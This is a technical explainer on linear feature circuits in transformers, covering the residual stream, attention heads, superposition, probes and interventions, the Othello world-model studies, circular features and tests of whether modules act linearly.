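# Linear Feature Circuits in Transformers: How They Are Found and How Far Linearity Holds

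## How a transformer's modules add to and subtract from a shared vector

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Training sets a transformer's weights, which are billions of numbers, and no engineer decides what any single weight is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network by finding which of its calculations produce a given output. A linear feature circuit is one form of explanation. To find one, they assume that properties of the text (this noun is plural, this passage is in French) correspond to directions in the space of the model's internal vectors. Each part of the network adds or removes some amount along those directions, and the task is to find the small set of parts and connections that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject.

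Linear feature circuits are more plausible in transformers than in most networks, because a transformer's modules communicate by adding to a shared vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the consequences in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the source of much of the field's vocabulary.

### The running sum

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix, W_E, assigns each token a vector. The model keeps one vector for each token position, and every later component changes that vector only by adding another vector to it. This running total is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it.

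Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The word "module" covers both a head and an MLP layer. At any one position,

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r(i) is the stream after layer i, a(i) is the sum of what that layer's heads write, and m(i) is what its MLP layer writes. The starting value r(0) is the token's embedding. Subtraction needs no operation of its own, since a module can remove a vector by adding its negative.

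In most designs the MLP layer reads r(i−1) + a(i), so its input includes what the heads have just written. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the heads and the MLP layer run in parallel and both read r(i−1). *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) describes several such variants, and the formula depends on which one a model uses.

After the last layer, the vector at a position equals the embedding plus everything the modules have added to it. For example, the larger open-weight model described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 36 layers, 64 heads in each, and a stream of 2,880 numbers per position. Ignoring constant terms, its final vector is therefore the sum of 2,341 vectors: one embedding, 2,304 head outputs and 36 MLP outputs.

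An unembedding matrix, W_U, turns that final vector into one score, called a logit, for each of the 201,088 tokens in the vocabulary. A softmax function then exponentiates the logits and rescales them to sum to one, which gives the probabilities for the next token. Each logit is the dot product of the final vector with one row of W_U. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit is the sum of each term's dot product with that row. One can therefore compute how much a particular head in layer 20 added directly to the logit for "are". One term in this sum involves no module, because the embedding also goes straight to the unembedding. That direct path, W_U W_E, can only carry statistics about which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

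Normalisation complicates this. The stream vector tends to get longer from layer to layer as modules add to it, and *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) gives this growth as the reason for a normalising step. In gpt-oss, each module reads a copy of the stream divided by the root mean square of its entries, and the stream itself is unchanged. The older method, layer normalisation, also subtracts the average entry. Elhage and colleagues show that everything in layer normalisation except the division is a fixed linear operation, which one can merge into the weights of the module that reads the result. The division is not fixed because the divisor depends on everything in the stream. This is also true of the last normalisation before the logits, so the number for the head in layer 20 holds only at the scale of that prompt.

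### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head's calculation has two parts with separate weights. The query-key (QK) part determines which positions the head reads from, and the output-value (OV) part determines what it copies from them.

Write x_j for the normalised stream at position j. The head multiplies x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a query and x_j by a matrix W_K to get a key. The dot product of the query and the key is the score for position i attending to position j, and a softmax over all positions up to i turns the scores into weights A(i, j), the attention pattern. Meanwhile the head multiplies each x_j by W_V to get a short value vector. It adds up the values in proportion to the attention pattern and multiplies the total by W_O to bring it back to the length of the stream. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, all of this fits in two lines:

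score(i, j) = x_i · W_QK x_j, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

h(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) W_OV x_j, with W_OV = W_O W_V

The heads of a layer can be treated as independent modules without approximation, because their combined output is a sum of separate head outputs. Textbooks usually describe the model as stacking the heads' results and multiplying them by a single large output matrix, which is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of that matrix and adding the products. In gpt-oss-120b, each head's query, key and value have 64 entries each, so a head can write into at most 64 of the stream's 2,880 dimensions, and two heads can easily write into parts of the space that do not overlap.

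Elhage and colleagues trained small models with one layer of heads and no MLP layers, read the heads' behaviour off the weights, and frequently found a kind of error that follows from the split between QK and OV. Suppose a single head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK part makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV part makes an attended "keep" raise the logits of "mind" and "bay". The OV part's output doesn't depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at", so the head must also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at".

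The split also lets us save every attention pattern from one run of the model and freeze the patterns at those values in a second run. Each head is then a fixed linear map from the stream to its output. In a model without MLP layers, if we ignore normalisation, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens. Later methods rely heavily on freezing attention patterns in this way.

An MLP layer multiplies the stream by an input matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function such as GeLU, which suppresses most negative values and lets large positive ones through, and then multiplies by an output matrix. The intermediate numbers are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. In gpt-oss-120b, 128 small networks called experts replace the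 single MLP layer, and a router picks four of them for each token. Their weighted sum is still added to the stream as one vector.

### Features, directions and circuits

Researchers used the terms "feature" and "circuit" before applying them to transformers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and made three claims that they called speculative. The first was that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, and the third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Their glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input (one number per input) and a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are neurons or directions and whose edges are the weights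 between them. One circuit in the paper detects cars by combining a window detector at the top of an image patch with a wheel detector at the bottom.

In the *Zoom In* definition of a circuit, edges run between adjacent layers, but a transformer's residual stream connects every module to every later one, so an edge can run from layer 3 to layer 30. Elhage and colleagues call the strength of such a connection a virtual weight and compute it by multiplying the output matrix of the earlier module by the input matrix of the later one. A transformer circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation that accounts for a given behaviour. Its nodes may be whole heads or MLP layers as well as single features, and its edges are the influences of one node on another.

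The other change is in which directions to examine. In InceptionV1, individual neurons were a natural first guess because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives those axes a special role and makes them a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating the whole space, and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect the 500th entry of the stream to mean anything in particular. MLP neurons do have a privileged basis, though researchers disagree about whether they are good units of explanation.

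### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions and currently holds (1, 2), and the feature "the subject is plural" has direction d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The strength of the feature is the dot product of the stream with d, which is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. An attention head then adds 1.5d to the stream, and after it an MLP layer adds −3.7d. The table tracks the stream and three readouts, each a dot product of the stream with a fixed direction.

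| Stage | Stream | Along d | Along (0.8, −0.6) | Along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 2) | 2.2 | −0.4 | 1 |
| Head adds (0.9, 1.2) | (1.9, 3.2) | 3.7 | −0.4 | 1.9 |
| MLP adds (−2.22, −2.96) | (−0.32, 0.24) | 0 | −0.4 | −0.32 |

The head raises the feature to 3.7 and the MLP layer erases it. Real models may also contain components that erase features. Elhage and colleagues saw MLP neurons whose output weights point almost exactly opposite to their input weights, and heads that attend mainly to their own position and write back nearly the negative of what they read. They suggest that these neurons and heads clear space in the stream for later use.

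The direction (0.8, −0.6) is orthogonal to d, so its readout stays at −0.4 throughout, and changes to the plural feature don't affect a module that reads along it. The direction (1, 0) has a dot product of 0.6 with d, so each unit of d that a module adds shifts the readout along (1, 0) by 0.6. That readout goes from 1 to 1.9 to −0.32 only because modules wrote along d, an effect called interference.

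Normalisation adds a second form of coupling that affects even orthogonal directions. If a later module reads the stream after division by its root mean square, the readout along (0.8, −0.6) is about −0.25 at the start, −0.15 after the head and −1.41 after the MLP layer. The head raises the plural feature by two thirds in the stream, but the feature's normalised readout rises only from 1.39 to 1.41. The effect is usually much smaller in a stream of 2,880 dimensions than in this two-dimensional example, because one feature makes up a small part of the total length and changes the divisor less.

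### Why directions overlap

A model could avoid interference by giving every feature an orthogonal direction, but a space of 2,880 dimensions has room for only 2,880 of those, and the model probably needs far more. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the MLP neurons in earlier layers alone outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. But high-dimensional spaces contain an enormous number of almost orthogonal directions, and the superposition hypothesis is that networks use these to represent more features than they have dimensions. *Zoom In* introduced the term for a case in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over neurons that respond mainly to dogs.

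In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can learn to represent more features than there are dimensions to hold them. They generated artificial features, each either zero or a random number between 0 and 1, and trained a small network to compress the features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on usually active features kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active and equally important, the network kept all five, arranged in a regular pentagon.

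In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours get values of about 0.31 and the other two get about −0.81. A small negative bias cancels the 0.31, and the ReLU at the output sets negative numbers to zero. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together, each gets a value of only 0.19, and the inactive feature between them gets 0.62. Superposition therefore helps only when features seldom occur together. It also requires the ReLU, without which the same network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

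*Toy Models of Superposition* concludes that superposition probably carries over to real models, but that it is much less certain whether the neat geometry does. Recent work still states the hypothesis the same way, that models represent far more features than they have dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that superposition results from architectures that permit such packing and is not inevitable in deep networks.

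### Three claims about linearity

Writers on this subject often use the word "linear" for three different claims, and the grounds for believing them are not at all alike.

Module outputs add up exactly in gpt-oss-120b. This follows from the code, so it doesn't need to be tested. But not all transformers keep a simple running sum in a single stream. BERT, an encoder model from 2018, normalises the stream itself after each addition, which repeatedly rescales earlier contributions. Some experimental designs use several streams. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) describes models of 10 to 28 billion parameters that keep four in parallel.

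The claim that features are directions is an empirical hypothesis, and it does not follow from the fact that modules add vectors to the stream. A model that adds vectors could still store the day of the week as an angle on a circle. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, which says that every feature is a direction. The weak form says only that some features are. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. In the linear picture, when several features are active, the stream holds the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its strength. This leaves open how the model computed those strengths, and the toy-model paper by Elhage and colleagues says that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions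 of the input.

A module's output is at best approximately linear in the features it reads. An attention head is linear if its attention pattern and normalisation divisor are held fixed, but in a normal run both change with the input. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function, which is why the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues could not extend its linear analysis from heads to MLP layers. In a mixture-of-experts model like gpt-oss-120b, a change in the residual stream may also send the token to different experts.

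The two-dimensional example shows how easily these claims can be confused. The plural feature had a strength of 3.7 when it reached the MLP layer, and the layer wrote −3.7d. A linear eraser, which always writes minus the feature's current strength along d, would do this. So would a layer that writes −3.7d whatever its input, or one that writes −3.7d only when the feature exceeds 3. If the head had written nothing, the feature would have stayed at 2.2. The linear eraser would then have brought it to 0, the constant writer would have brought it to −1.5, and the layer with the threshold would have left it at 2.2. All three layers add to the stream and use d as a direction, but only the eraser responds linearly, and a single prompt is not enough to tell them apart.

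## Testing whether a feature is a direction

The two-dimensional example gave the direction of the plural feature. In a real model, a researcher has to find the direction and show that the feature is in fact a direction. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that every feature is a direction, so one sound counterexample would refute it. The weak form, that some features are directions, is very hard to refute because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a defender can always reply that the hypothesis didn't cover the feature in question. They counted two new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of the papers they classify assume the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify a method.

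Linearity should be tested one feature at a time. Each claim should specify the model, the place in the model, the feature, the set of inputs, and whether the model uses the feature or it can merely be read from the activations. A feature is linearly readable at a given place if, for some matrix W and offset b, Wr + b estimates the feature from the activation r with an average error below a tolerance fixed in advance. The model uses the feature if changing it there changes the output in the way expected for that feature.

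### Probes

A linear probe tests whether a feature can be read from a network's activations with a linear function. Researchers collect the activation r for each of many inputs whose feature value is known, then fit a vector w and an offset b so that w · r + b predicts the value. They usually test the probe on held-out inputs and compare it with a second probe trained on activations from a network with random weights, since even a random network preserves some information about its input. A successful probe shows that a later module could read the feature with one matrix multiplication, but not that any module does.

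In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) describe an experiment in which the direction that best predicted a feature was the least effective for changing the model's output. They fitted probes for people's birth years to the activations of Llama-2-7B, an open model with 4,096 numbers per position, using 8,000 names. An ordinary least-squares probe explained about 93% of the variance in birth year. To test whether the model used the probe's direction, they replaced one person's component along it with another person's value, then checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved to the other person's. The mean squared error with the least-squares probe was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, explained only 75% of the variance but reduced the error to 7.1. Distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction for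 the intervention itself, reduced the error to 6.4, but a readout along that direction explained just 31% of the variance.

The cause is a formula. If one describes the activations by their principal components (uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them), the weight a probe puts on each component is

weight = covariance with the feature / (variance along the component + λ/n)

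where n is the number of examples and λ is the ridge penalty, which is zero for least squares. Suppose the feature has a standard deviation of 1. A component that also has a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.8 with the feature, gets a least-squares weight of 0.8. An irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 0.001 will typically show a chance covariance of about 0.00001 in 8,000 examples. Dividing by its variance, 0.000001, gives a weight of about 11, so the probe points almost entirely along a component where the activations barely vary. Setting λ to 10,000 adds 1.25 to both divisors, and the weights become 0.36 and 0.00001.

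Emneby and colleagues measured the fit on the same names they had used for fitting, so some of the 93% is overfitting. Held-out data would correct for that, but it would not necessarily show whether the fitted direction is one that controls the output. In a toy transformer, they could list every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, which eliminated sampling noise. The least-squares probe still read the feature almost perfectly while lying nearly at right angles to the directions that controlled the output.

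Even a perfect probe vector can differ from the feature's direction. Suppose feature A has direction (1, 0) and feature B has direction (0.6, 0.8). A probe for A that ignores B has to be orthogonal to B's direction, for example (1, −0.75). Adding this probe vector to the stream would raise A by 1.56 and lower B by 0.94. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* makes the general point that probes and displacements are different mathematical objects, and that converting between them requires choosing a way to measure angles. They are easy to mix up because software stores both as lists of numbers of the same length.

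### Interventions, scaling and addition

An intervention tests whether the model uses the candidate direction. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream or, as Emneby and colleagues did, replaces the stream's component along it with the component from another input. The output is then compared with a prediction made beforehand. It has to change in the predicted way, and by more than it does after a push of equal size along a random direction, because a large push in almost any direction will disturb a model.

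If pushing activations along a direction changes the behaviour, then the direction affects that behaviour, but a feature that is only on or off would pass this test too. If the feature varies in strength along the direction, more of the feature should mean a larger component along it, and doubling the push should roughly double its effect, at least over some range. Features should also add: pushing along two directions at once should have the sum of their separate effects, and pushing along one should leave unrelated features unchanged. Later nonlinear modules can disrupt both the scaling and the addition even when the feature is stored linearly.

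### The Othello board

The best-known case where a linear test first failed and then succeeded is a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model was given only lists of moves, yet its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To test whether it represented the board, they trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of tiles at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% they got wrong on a random network. A probe with one hidden layer reached an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model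 had no simple linear representation of the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The table gives the share of tiles each probe classified correctly at four of their eight reading points, in order of depth.

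| Probe | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 88.6% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 94.8% | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m × t = +1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from the two even if the model stores both as directions. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that a linear probe could read the relabelled board, even in a one-layer model.

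The intervention confirmed that the model uses these directions. In 1,000 test positions, Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream at every layer, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without an intervention. Li and colleagues' more elaborate method, which adjusts activations by repeated gradient steps through the nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12 errors. Erasing a disc with the "empty" direction averaged 0.02.

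A failed linear probe is therefore evidence only against the feature as labelled, and a researcher who is free to change the label can explain away almost any failure. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a neuron that stores the square of a distance. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but represents squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravitation. In Othello, the attention heads provide evidence for the new labels beyond the probe's accuracy, since some attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. However, the board doesn't account for everything the model does. Late in the game, the model often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes recover the full board, so it may also have a simpler way of finding them.

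### Concepts in language models

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) tested 27 concepts in Llama-2-7B using pairs of words that differ in just one respect, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. If gender is a direction, the differences between the unembedding vectors of all such pairs should point roughly the same way. To avoid circularity, the paper compared each pair with an average direction computed from the other pairs, with 100,000 random word pairs as a control. For 26 of the concepts, the pairs aligned with the average far better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part.

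Park and colleagues then turned these directions into steering vectors and added them to the final stream vector after prompts such as "Long live the". As they increased the strength from 0 to 0.4, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. The preference for "King" over "king" stayed the same, as one would expect if gender and capitalisation are separate features that add. At the last layer, the log of the ratio between two words' probabilities is a dot product with the final vector, so it must change in proportion to the strength of any vector added. This makes the proportional scaling in the experiment less informative than it looks. The more informative findings are that one direction works for many word pairs and does not change unrelated contrasts.

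The angles between concept directions also depend on the inner product used to measure them. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every final stream vector by the inverse transpose of A would change these angles but leave the model's probabilities identical. Training therefore doesn't single out the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues replaced it with aᵀ C⁻¹ b, where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, and found that concepts that can vary independently were nearly orthogonal under this measure. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extended the account to features without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and tested it on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

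*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes the significance of the orthogonality in both papers, because orthogonality appears almost everywhere, including where the theory predicts it shouldn't. Lee and colleagues cite a result that correcting for the covariance can make even random vectors nearly orthogonal. These objections don't undermine the finding that word pairs align, since Park and colleagues compared their alignment with that of random pairs. But the theory covers only the last layer, and nobody has explained why linear probes and interventions tend to work best in the middle layers instead.

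Training data may partly explain why some features are linear and others are not. A study covered in Lee and colleagues' survey found that in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, relations whose words often occur together in training, such as country and capital, tended to have a linear form, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, did not.

### How many features can a module read?

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions are needed to read features linearly under superposition. They separate two assumptions that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the feature's strength. Linear accessibility means that, for each feature, a dot product with some probe vector recovers that strength to within an error ε.

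Let m be the number of features and k the largest number active at once. Classical results on compressed sensing show that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough if any decoding method is allowed. For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues proved that k² log m dimensions are enough and that at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, in each case up to a factor that depends on ε. With k fixed, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But doubling k roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear decoding and roughly quadruples those needed for linear decoding.

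The square comes from interference. A probe for one feature picks up a little of every other active feature, and for the total to stay below ε in the worst case, each overlap must be at most about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow with k²/ε². The logarithm comes from having to keep overlaps small for all m features at once. Adding an offset and a nonlinear activation to each probe, which makes it much like a single MLP neuron, doesn't significantly reduce the d required.

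The theorem shows that superposition and linear reading are compatible in principle. We can't use it to calculate how many features a given model stores, because the bounds have unspecified constants and k is unknown for real text. For linear reading to work, each feature's probe vector must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions, as in the example of A and B above. The features' own directions may overlap heavily, so a high cosine similarity between two of them doesn't prove that they interfere.

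### Circles, helices and onions

The best-known counterexamples to the strong hypothesis are circular features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. The paper grouped learned features that pointed in similar directions and examined the shape each group made. In both models, the days of the week and the months each lay around a circle in calendar order.

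Two unrelated features can take up two dimensions, just as a circle does, so Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, like two breeds of dog. Points around a circle meet neither condition. Their coordinates aren't independent, because a point with a given horizontal coordinate can have at most two vertical coordinates. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models compute with these circles when answering questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

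Other features are curved too. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three language models represent the numbers in two-digit addition as a helix. One part of the representation grows with the number, and others repeat, such as one that tracks the last digit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model counts the characters since the last line break, and its activations for successive counts form a curve in a space of a few dimensions.

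Chris Olah of Anthropic replied in 2024 that features like these can still be linear. He defines linearity as features combining by addition and becoming more intense by scaling, which doesn't require them to be one-dimensional. The vector for Tuesday can be added to the vectors of other features, and it can be longer or shorter. Engels and colleagues now accept this. They say their circles contradict the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but not the claim that activations are sparse sums of features, provided each feature may have a few dimensions.

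Any seven points fit into six dimensions, however they are arranged. Finding that a feature with few values lies in a small subspace therefore shows very little about whether the feature is linear. The evidence has to come from tests of addition and scaling.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether the weekday representations form a continuous circle. If they did, a point between Tuesday and Wednesday should mean something, such as late on Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had reported that the time of day shifts the representation towards a neighbouring day. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted it by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering along the ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted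 for a train's departure, but steering along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. In 32,799 passages of ordinary text ending in a weekday, the activations clustered at seven places with little between them.

On this evidence, the weekdays look more like seven overlapping directions than one circular quantity. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation varied mainly along the lines running outward from the center through each day, rather than around the ring. This is what we would expect if each day were a direction with a strength. But seven unrelated directions would be unlikely to fall in calendar order, so a list of directions doesn't fully describe how the weekdays are represented.

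Magnitude codes are a harder case for Olah's definition. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units, an older type of network that carries a single state vector from token to token, to repeat a sequence. The smallest networks stored each token at a scale that depended on its position. Multiplying a token's vector by ten therefore changes its position instead of its intensity. No subspace holds one position alone, so the representation isn't linear even in the multidimensional sense. However, the larger networks in the study developed linear representations, and the finding concerns recurrent networks, not transformers.

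### Why not allow any map?

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows a problem with using nonlinear maps to search for features that may be curved or layered. The paper examines a common standard for claiming that a network carries out an algorithm. Researchers specify a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, use it to replace a variable's value with its value on another input, and check that the network's output changes as the algorithm would predict. They usually restrict the map to rotations of the activation space, but the standard doesn't require this.

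Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map is unrestricted, almost any algorithm can be matched to any network under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are, roughly, that different inputs leave different activations and that each possible output can be produced by some activation in the chosen layer. A sufficiently flexible map can then act as a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation, works out the algorithm's variables, makes the requested change, and returns an activation that leads to the right output. The match is perfect even if the network doesn't compute those variables. In randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task, their maps reached 100% accuracy on finding the indirect object of a sentence (completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", where both names have come up earlier).

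A linear map can't hold such a table for a large and varied set of inputs, so its success depends much more on how the model has arranged the information. Modules also begin by multiplying what they read by a matrix, so a linear map is a reasonable guess about what they can extract in one step. Neither reason shows that models store everything linearly. Linear searches would miss the onion codes, and a linear search with the wrong labels missed the Othello board. A failed linear search shows only that no linear map of that kind finds the feature as labelled.

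Some nonlinear maps can still be useful, because the theorem concerns maps of unlimited flexibility. Li and colleagues' small nonlinear probe did far worse on a random network than on the trained one, so the probe can't have been computing the board state by itself. Its accuracy depended on information in the trained model, although a simpler description of that information turned out to exist.

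## Testing whether a module changes features linearly

Even if a researcher knows the directions of all the features that an MLP layer reads and writes, the layer may compute the output features from the input features nonlinearly, as the layer with a threshold did in the two-dimensional example. A circuit diagram with a fixed weight on each edge, such as "each unit of plural adds 0.7 to the logit of 'are'", is accurate only if those weights stay the same across inputs.

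### One neuron, three starting points

Let x be the strength of a feature, and suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(x − 2). The output is zero until x passes 2, and then it rises by the same amount as x. An experimenter adds 1 to x in three different texts.

| x before | x after | Output before | Output after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

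No single weight fits all three rows. But if x always lies between 3 and 6 in the text the researcher collects, the rule "output = x − 2" fits perfectly, even on held-out text. The rule fails when someone switches the feature off (x = 0), because it predicts −2 and the neuron outputs 0. A linear fit is therefore reliable only over the range of inputs it was fitted on.

### How to run the test

The researcher first records, over many tokens, the strengths u of the features entering the module and the strengths v of the features leaving it. The strengths v should be measured from the module's own output, before the model adds it to the residual stream. The researcher then fits v ≈ Wu + c and measures the error on held-out text separately for each output feature, because the average error can be low even when a few important features fit badly.

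The linear map can be compared with a small neural network fitted to the same data. If the network explains 95% of the variance in a feature and the linear map explains 93%, there is little nonlinearity left to find. If both explain 50%, the list of input features is probably incomplete, and we can conclude little about linearity.

The second half of the test is an intervention. The researcher changes input feature j by δ, runs the module, and compares the change in output feature k with the predicted W_kj δ. The researcher has to repeat this at many starting points and with several values of δ, some negative. The intervention also checks the weights themselves, which are estimated from correlations. If plural nouns in the text usually follow "these", least squares may put weight on the "these" feature even though the module uses only the plural feature.

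An exploratory experiment on Pythia-70M, a small open model, carried out the first half. It used sparse autoencoders to find features in the stream before each MLP layer and in the layer's output, then predicted the output features from the input features, once with a linear map and once with a small network. A feature counted as linear if the linear map's normalised error exceeded the network's by less than 0.001. By this standard, 78% of features were linear in layer 1 and between 96% and 99.1% in layers 2 to 5. Some of the fitted weights are easy to interpret, such as those for one output feature in layer 1, which was roughly 0.26 × "former" + 0.23 × "old" + 0.10 × "young".

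These percentages probably overstate how well the linear map works. The threshold was arbitrary, and most learned features are rarely active. A feature with strength 1 on one token in 2,000 has a mean square of 0.0005, so on that scale a map that always predicted zero would pass. The worst failures mostly involved features with very high activations, often on the first tokens of a text or its first full stop. The test included no interventions, so the weights could reflect features that merely occur together.

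### Where the nonlinearity enters

The most obvious source of nonlinearity is the MLP layer's activation function. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) writes a transformer's output vector as a sum of terms and finds that only the MLP term isn't a linear combination of vectors. The other nonlinear operations reduce to scalar corrections, such as the normalisation divisor. The paper also fitted a linear map from each MLP layer's input to its output and concluded that the layers were not effectively linear in practice.

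Scalars that depend on the input still matter, though, because they multiply other quantities that depend on the input. Many recent models do this in gated MLP layers. Each hidden unit in Llama 3 computes two numbers, using a separate matrix for each, then passes the first through a smooth function called Swish and multiplies the result by the second. Raising the second number by 1 adds 2 to the unit's output if the Swish result is 2, but only 0.1 if it is 0.1. Doubling a feature that contributes strongly to both numbers can quadruple the output.

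Attention also involves a product. Increasing a feature at the current position can shift a head's attention to another token, so the head copies a different vector. Transcoders, which approximate an MLP layer with a few active features, are one way to address the MLP part of the problem, but not the attention part.

### Linear at one input

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) expresses whole language models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, as sets of matrices without changing any weights. Each set has one matrix per input token, and the products of these matrices with their token embeddings add up to the model's final vector. The relative error is about one part in a million at 32-bit precision.

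The method freezes the attention pattern, the normalisation divisor and the MLP gate, which makes the remaining computation linear. For example, the Swish function is x times sigmoid(x). At x = 1 the sigmoid is 0.731, so freezing it turns Swish into multiplication by 0.731, which gives the exact output at that point. The table compares this frozen map with the tangent line at x = 1, which uses the function's true slope there (0.928) and a constant.

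| x | Swish(x) | Frozen gate | Tangent line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.462 | 1.659 |
| −1 | −0.269 | −0.731 | −1.124 |

The frozen map is exact at x = 1 but gets even a small change in x wrong, because the gate also changes with x. The tangent line handles the small change well but fails at x = −1. Golden says the matrices reproduce the output only at the exact input, not near it, so "locally linear" in the paper's title overstates the result.

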